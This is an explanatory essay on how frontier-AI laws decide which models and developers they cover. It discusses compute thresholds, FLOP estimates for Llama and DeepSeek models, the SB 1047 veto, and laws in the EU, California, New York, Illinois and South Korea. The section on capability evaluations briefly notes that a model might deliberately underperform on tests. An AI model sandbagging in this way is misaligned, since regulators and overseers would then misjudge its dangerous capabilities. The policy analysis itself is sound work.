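# Compute thresholds, capability triggers and the case for regulating only the leading AI developers

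## What does a regulatory trigger do, and what is training compute?

A regulatory trigger is the condition that determines which models or developers have obligations under a law on advanced artificial intelligence. Legislators writing rules for the most capable models have mostly based the trigger on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They could instead base it on what a model can do or on the size of the company behind it. The choice matters because training a leading model costs so much that many people in the debate think a well-placed trigger can confine the burden to a handful of laboratories.

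A trigger determines only which developers a law covers. The law's obligations are what those developers must then do, which might be to register a model, publish a safety plan, admit outside testers or delay a release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the state's governor, describes the design problem as determining "which entities must comply with which obligations". Older laws have the same structure. In the United States, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, while banks with at least $250 billion in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Most proposals for frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability of the day, resemble the banking rule, which singles out very large firms, more than the labour rule,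 which exempts very small ones.

### Two ways to draw the line wrongly

A trigger can go wrong by covering harmless models, whose developers then pay for unnecessary precautions, or by missing dangerous ones. Some mistakes are unavoidable because risk rises gradually while a threshold is a single point, and because regulators can usually measure only a proxy for the danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that a low compute threshold may cover too much and a high one too little. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, a regulator needs a measure that tracks the danger more closely, and Heim and Koessler note that better measures are much harder to take.

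California's legislators knowingly accepted that their 2025 law on frontier models could come to miss some dangerous models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

How much error a law can tolerate depends on how heavy its obligation is. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the models near the line are dangerous, and that the obligation costs *c* per model and averts harm worth *b* for each dangerous one. Covering those models is worthwhile if *p* exceeds *c*/*b*. To use invented figures, if a report to the regulator costs $20,000 and gives early warning worth $20 million, the duty breaks even when one model in a thousand is dangerous, even though 999 reports are needless for each useful one.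 If delaying a release costs $50 million and averts $500 million of harm, the break-even point is one in ten. Nobody can put firm numbers on these quantities for AI. A heavier duty will also often prevent more harm, so the tolerable error depends on the ratio of cost to harm averted. Still, a report costs so little that a crude trigger may be enough for a reporting duty, while a duty to hold back a product needs a better one.

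Heavy obligations also tend to make the measure that triggers them less reliable. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops in 2023, warned that attaching stringent requirements to compute would give developers a strong incentive to find creative ways of accounting for it. They pointed to American banking, where a requirement to report transactions above $10,000 has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They preferred to begin with reporting, which would let the government see what developers were building. They also described two ways to assign the burden of correcting mistakes. A law can define the covered models narrowly and use further criteria to add more, or define them broadly and let companies show that they deserve an exemption.

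Heim and Koessler similarly propose a two-stage trigger, because compute is a weak measure of danger. Compute would serve as a first filter, determining which developers must notify the authorities and test their models. Most of the heavier measures would then depend on the test results.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which are arranged in a fixed structure and adjusted during training. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token of English averages just under four characters. During training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Large models are trained this way on trillions of tokens.

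Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The usual American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times as high.

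Developers train a model in two main stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes pre-training as the massive first stage, in which the model learns from simple tasks such as predicting the next word. Post-training then tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills, such as coding or reasoning. Inference means running the model after training, for example to answer a user's question. Inference also takes computation, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the existing compute thresholds, found that all of them count training and none attaches an obligation to inference.

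A simple formula gives the approximate size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. *CWM* (2025), a technical paper on a model for writing code, shows how to derive it. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass starts from the error and calculates how the parameter should change and how the error depends on the inputs, which is needed to correct earlier layers. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which adds four operations and brings the total to six.

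Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) sets out. Training a model on a trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as running it on three trillion.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which made training compute a standard quantity in the field, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) still calls the estimate the standard approximation. It omits attention, the step in which a language model compares the tokens of a text with one another. The compute that attention needs for each token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were short relative to the size of their models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research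 service, checked whether the omission matters for a large modern model, Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They advise using more detailed formulas if developers begin to train mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

### Three models on either side of the line

Many developers no longer publish the two inputs. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, have no figure for training compute, and that many of those without one are among the newest leading models. Older and more open models make better examples. Meta's paper gives the inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give them for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

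| Model | Parameters in use for each token | Pre-training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | below | below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | just below | below |

Llama is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Its training compute was 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total Meta reports. That is almost four times the European threshold and a little more than a third of the American one.

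DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but the table counts only 37 billion because the model is a mixture of experts. Its designers divided much of each layer into many small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, along with some shared experts that process every token. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so their parameters add nothing to the compute needed to process it. Different tokens go to different experts, so a whole training run uses all 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only about one-eighteenth of them. Erben and colleagues therefore put only the 37 billion active parameters into the formula.

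DeepSeek's records of chip use support the figure of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. The chips were H800s, a variant of Nvidia's H100, for which Erben and colleagues give a peak of nearly 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format and roughly double that in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. That puts the chips at between a sixth and a third of their peak, which is plausible because large training runs usually achieve between 20% and 60%. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, but each chip would have had to run at about three times its 8-bit peak, which is impossible.

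Llama's training run used more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, although DeepSeek reported that its model outperformed the other open models of the time. Both runs are now small compared with those at the frontier. The largest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, which is about 25 times the figure for Llama.

The formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute about 3% below the European threshold of 10^25, and post-training adds to that. Post-training took only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to pre-training compute, though they knew of a case as high as 14%. Anything much over 3% would put V4-Pro over the threshold if the regulator counts post-training. European guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to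 30%, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Although compute is among the easier things to measure about a model, an estimate this close to the threshold cannot by itself settle which side the model is on.

### Compute, capability and entity

Lawmakers have some less common options, such as counting a model's users, much as the European Union places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users a month. But most proposals for frontier AI use one or more of three types of trigger.

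A compute trigger, or compute threshold, places obligations on a developer once a model's training compute passes a stated amount. The amount can be fixed, such as 10^25 FLOP, or set relative to the largest training run so far, in which case it rises as the largest runs grow. A similar trigger uses training cost instead of compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs.

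A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, as shown in tests or in actual use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, where a high enough score would identify models that could help an attacker. It compares this with the American limit on lead in children's products, which relies on laboratory tests of the product. With a capability trigger, a developer can't know for certain whether the law applies until there is a model to test.

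An entity-based trigger depends on a feature of the developer, such as its revenue, head count or research spending. California combines this with compute. Its law defines a frontier developer by training compute. Among these, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

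## Why did regulators start with training compute?

In 2023, regulators were most worried about models that did not exist yet. GPT-4, that year's leading model, offered little help to a would-be bioterrorist, but nobody knew what its successors would be able to do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued that models trained with substantially more compute than any before them might help people acquire weapons of mass destruction or break into critical software, and that this was likely enough to justify regulating them. A law aimed at such models needs a trigger that works before anyone can test them. Anderljung and Korinek called a compute threshold "a first step", but acknowledged that it was indirect, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

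Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for starting with training compute, arguing that it has six useful properties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) has a similar list and adds that compute is essential to training a model.

### What a count of operations gives a regulator

The argument depends most on the claim that risk rises with compute, which Heim and Koessler call the most important of the six properties and perhaps the most controversial. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and lower loss tends to bring greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. People also rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. If each of these steps holds, a regulator can rank models by likely danger without examining them.

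Each link between compute and risk is loose. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls smoothly. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Combining the links weakens the relationship further. In an invented example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were independent, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore describe compute as a very crude proxy for risk.

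Compute is also easy to count, and it gives a single number that means the same thing from year to year, whereas tests of capability soon go out of date. The developer and the regulator can therefore agree on whether the law applies, except when a model is very close to the threshold.

For a given design and training method, a developer who evades a compute threshold by using less compute gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could lower a benchmark score without weakening the model. Better algorithms do let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters less for regulation than for assigning blame, because a model that falls below the threshold through better algorithms is just as capable as one above it.

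Developers estimate a leading model's training compute in advance because the run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and they need to budget for it. This lets a regulator impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft.

Outsiders can also check training compute. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, so regulators can verify a developer's report without demanding trade secrets. Heim and Koessler suggest that countries could use similar checks on one another's commitments.

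Finally, compute costs money, so a compute threshold exempts small developers without a separate rule for them. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. These figures cover only chip rental for the final run. They assume a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to average roughly 70% of its peak 16-bit speed to complete 10^26 operations. At a more usual 40%, the run would cost about $125 million. Most start-ups and universities could not afford either sum in 2024. Anderljung and Korinek likewise expected the rules to reach only a handful of rich companies, but they warned that burdening those companies could concentrate the market further. They wanted governments to subsidise smaller developers and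 use antitrust powers.

### How the alternatives compare

Heim and Koessler graded eleven possible measures on these properties. They describe the grades, which are their own judgements, as a first pass. The table shows six of the measures.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training | Ease of outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
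| Training compute | medium | high | high | yes | high |
| Number of parameters | low to medium | high | medium | yes | high |
| Amount and quality of data | medium | medium | medium to high | yes | medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | medium to high | medium | low to medium | no | medium |
| Number of users | high for some risks, low for others | high | high | no | medium |
| Risk estimates | high | low | medium | yes | medium |

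Training compute scores well on everything that makes a rule workable, although it is not the measure that correlates best with risk, which is what regulators care about.

Parameters are as easy to count as training compute but less useful to a regulator. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama took far more compute to train. Developers can also remove parameters after training with little loss of ability. The amount of training data can be counted too, but its quality has no standard measure, and good data can make up for a smaller quantity. The formula for training compute already includes both parameters and training tokens, so a compute threshold captures much of what either could add.

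The number of users is a good guide to how many people an error could affect. But regulators learn this number only after a model is released, and it doesn't indicate the danger from a model stolen before anyone has used it.

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, measure danger more directly than training compute does, but they are hard to do well. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A company can choose tests that suit it, and a model might deliberately underperform. A regulator may have to repeat the tests to check a company's results, and in 2024 few regulators had the expertise to do so.

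Estimating risk directly would be ideal, but there is little history from which to judge the chance of a catastrophe. Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. They thought it promising and useful inside companies, but advised regulators not to use it because researchers had not agreed on how to measure it.

### The first-filter principle

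Because compute is such a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would use it only as the first stage of a two-stage trigger, and base the final choice of safeguards on test results. They would allow compute to trigger some precautions before the tests, provided the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Similarly, American environmental regulators first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

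Heim and Koessler allow an exception for rules with thresholds so high that they affect only a few rich companies, such as a requirement that the largest cloud providers verify their customers' identities. They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and a model of any size can infringe copyright or privacy.

The principle partly answers a criticism from Sara Hooker, who then led the research nonprofit of the AI company Cohere. Hooker wrote in July 2024 that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited function that a threshold should have. If compute only selects models for testing, the developer of a harmless model above the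 threshold has to run some tests and do little else. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested, so a first filter still has to be good at catching dangerous models.

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" largely by capability, as broad models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Nobody could apply that definition to a model still being planned, so the order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological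 sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, at which a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

Companies above the model threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of any red-team tests, which are deliberate searches for dangerous behaviour. The order did not require them to seek approval or hold back a release. Heim and Koessler considered this a proper use of a compute threshold, and noted that having to report test results would in practice push companies to run the tests.

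In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also estimated that the threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The department expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. Every quarter, companies would have had to declare any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. A capability trigger could not support this duty, because a model can't be tested before it is trained.

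Heim and Koessler were unsure that the biological threshold made sense. Researchers had less evidence that compute predicts ability in specialised biological tools, where the quality of the data matters much more. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many more developers. The Commerce Department left these tools out of its proposed rule and planned a separate survey.

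President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). A 2026 order created a category of "covered frontier models", but oversight of them is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, attached much heavier duties to the same threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From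 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute figures.

The cost test protected small developers as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, $100 million would buy ten times as much compute after seven years, and well before then a training run of just over 10^26 operations would cost too little for the bill to cover. Wiener defended the compute figure as a way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm.

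Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. From 2026 it would also have needed an independent audit every year. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. That prohibition depended on an assessment of the model, consistent with the first-filter principle. But compute and cost alone triggered the requirements for the shutdown capability, the protocol and the audits, and the definition of a covered model made no exception for models that tests had shown to be harmless.

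Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

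Newsom was right that the bill left a gap for small models. SB 1047 had only a general threshold, while the federal order had at least tried to cover specialised biological models with one a thousand times lower. His complaint about context is less convincing, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not its developer sells it for high-risk work. Laws on particular uses can also operate alongside a law on the most capable models, and Newsom mentioned having signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He also did not say in his message how a regulator should decide which models to examine for their "actual risks".

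### Replies to the veto

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, focused its reply on that omission. It argued that without a legal threshold, regulators would have to require tests of every new model for dangerous capabilities. That would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly have none, and the cost would ruin many start-ups but not the largest companies. The article defended thresholds for what it called "anticipated" risks, which come from capabilities that no model has yet but some may soon have. Such capabilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, since those had consistently been the most capable language models. A regulator could set the threshold between GPT-4's training compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, test any model that crossed it, and raise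 it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

This is a good argument for using compute to spot a new danger when it first appears. It does not cover what happens later, when better algorithms bring the same capability to smaller models. Transformer deliberately left aside whether thresholds should then rise or fall, although Newsom's worry about small models is strongest on that question.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had pointed out this weakness. Ball had opposed SB 1047 since the week it was introduced, warning in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would in effect outlaw new open-source models. After the veto, Ball described a dilemma in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, so regulators have to raise it. But developers also learn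 to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those that first caused concern. Ball wrote that eighteen months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

Ball also worried that SB 1047 would probably not have covered OpenAI's o1 models, released that September, which improved their answers by using compute after training to reason for longer. Transformer replied that a law could count other kinds of compute too, or add a clause for models of similar capability, though it admitted that such a clause was "a bit of a fudge". Ball also suggested that a developer might split a training run among several data centres to hide its size. Transformer thought it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is a fair answer for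 a well-known company, but Ball had said much the same about OpenAI and was thinking of less visible developers.

Even so, Ball conceded that the 2023 order had been "a plausible first draft". Ball thought its basic purpose was to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the government about their plans, and that compute thresholds were "fine for that contingent and transitory need". Ball objected to relying on thresholds for anything lasting or costly, and later proposed regulating companies instead of models. Heim and Koessler were more confident that thresholds would remain useful, but they also opposed using compute alone to assign the heaviest duties.

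California's legislators kept a compute threshold in their 2025 law but required less of the developers it covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while one that also meets the law's revenue test must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lets the developer set the standards in that framework.

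## Which models and developers do current laws and bills cover?

Five laws on the most capable AI models are in effect or soon will be, and all of them rely on training compute. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions that use a threshold of 10^26 operations. South Korea uses the same figure with two extra conditions. The European Union uses 10^25, but only as a presumption that a developer can challenge. Several American bills, including two that California legislators introduced on 7 December 2026, would add new triggers or change the existing ones.

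| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Compute test | Company test | Capability test | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | duties apply since August 2025 | above 10^25 creates a presumption | none | "high impact capabilities" | European Commission, which can also designate single models |
| California SB 53 | in effect since January 2026 | above 10^26 | over $500 million in revenue, for heavier duties | none | Legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
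| New York RAISE Act | takes effect January 2027 | above 10^26 | same as California | none | Legislature, on yearly advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | takes effect January 2027 | above 10^26 | same as California | none | General Assembly, on yearly advice from 2029 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | in effect since January 2026 | 10^26 or more | none for the safety duties | state-of-the-art technology and potential for wide, significant impact | government, by decree and ministry notice |
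| FRONTIER Act (federal), as introduced | bill | above 10^26 | tiers by developer size | none reported | Commerce Department, by rule |
| California AB 1 | bill | 10^25 | no change from SB 53 reported | none reported | no change from SB 53 reported |
| California SB 27 | bill | at least one model above 10^25 | over $1 billion of frontier research spending in 12 months | none reported | no special power reported |

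### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act treats compute as evidence of capability, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

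The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Commission published guidelines on the procedure in July 2025, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. It can then contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results or scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its training compute. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, this evidence must concern what the model can do. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case, even if the model is harmless. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation and, if that fails, again after another six months.

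The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the amount of compute. The Commission may use the cost, duration or energy use of the training in place of the amount of compute. No official in California, New York or Illinois has a comparable power. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations turned out to be dangerous, European regulators could bring it under the Act with a decision, while an American state would need a new law.

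The guidelines set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for counting a model as general-purpose, if it can produce language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. By the formula in the first section, a model with one billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, are exempt even above 10^23 if they lack general abilities.

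For the 10^25 test, developers must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes post-training and generating synthetic training data, even data they later discarded. They can leave out failed experiments, evaluations, synthetic data that was already public, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training alone fell just short of the threshold, so counting the compute used to generate synthetic data for it, if DeepSeek generated any, could take the model over.

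Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model met the test. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Office will base its enforcement on them, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

### California, New York and Illinois

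SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer.

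The same law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biological model would not meet this definition, however much compute its developer used. The 2023 federal order set a separate, much lower threshold for such models, but none of the three state laws has one.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so the law covers it from the start of the training run, before it has a model to test. It must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue also exceeds $500 million.

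The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, which the law defines by control. A laboratory owned by a large technology company therefore counts as large even if it sells nothing itself, but not if the company holds only a minority stake without control. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales pass $500 million in March does not take on the heavier duties until the following January.

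New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It no longer has the distillation clause, so a model distilled from a very capable one will not be a frontier model under New York law if it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

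The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the Empire AI research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law's compute and revenue tests match California's. From 2028, large frontier developers will also need an independent audit every year. Illinois therefore requires more than California does of developers that meet the same tests, but it does not identify dangerous models any more precisely.

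None of the three states lets a regulator change the 10^26 figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are similar to the properties for which Heim and Koessler favoured compute, so they tend to favour a compute test. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and recommend amendments, but the act gives it no stated power over the definitions. Illinois's emergency management agency will send recommendations to legislators from 2029 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

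*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that early choices will shape the law for years, and the first one it lists is which companies to cover. It also notes that California's law inspired the other two, so an error in its definitions affects all three states, and each would have to correct it separately.

### South Korea

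South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act's safety duties apply only to a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, represents the state of the art, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

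The second condition makes the trigger partly relative. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might be covered when it is new and drop out once better models appear, even if it remains just as dangerous. A fixed threshold would keep covering it. The third condition resembles a capability test, but it depends on a judgement about possible effects instead of a score. According to a January 2026 news story, reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, the Korean government believed no current model met the standard. Epoch AI has since estimated that training GPT-6 Astra took about nine times the compute in the Korean threshold, so for that model at least, only the other two conditions remain in question.

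The act doesn't include the compute figure. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes September 2025 drafts of a decree and ministry notices that specified who was covered. Officials can revise decrees and notices faster than a parliament can amend a statute. The drafts presented compute and other risk criteria as alternatives, but according to Eichen, the final guidance requires all three conditions, which makes the trigger considerably narrower.

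Korea separately requires a foreign company without a local address to appoint a representative in the country if it has annual revenue above 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or at least one million daily Korean users. This duty depends on the company's size, not on training compute.

### The bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the original version covered models above 10^26 operations and divided their developers into tiers by size. It would have required large developers to publish a safety framework, and the very largest to also hire licensed outside verifiers. It would also have let the Commerce Department change the thresholds by rule, which none of the three states allows its regulators to do.

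Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compared the revision with two other federal proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. By the reasoning in the first section, a law that lets the government block models needs a more accurate trigger than one that requires developers to publish reports.

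California's two new bills are more specific about coverage. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, writes in *RTFB* that AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25, which would match the European threshold. A training run of that size cost roughly $7 million to $12.5 million at the 2024 prices given earlier. Far more companies can afford that than can afford a 10^26 run, so sparing small developers from the heavier duties would depend more on the revenue test.

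California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of AI research by limiting the share of compute a company can use to develop more capable models and making the company wait before it uses a new model to automate its own AI research. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is among its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

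These limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer". *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. A training run of that size costs around $10 million, so whether a developer is covered almost always depends on the spending test. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test also covers companies that spend heavily before they have any sales.

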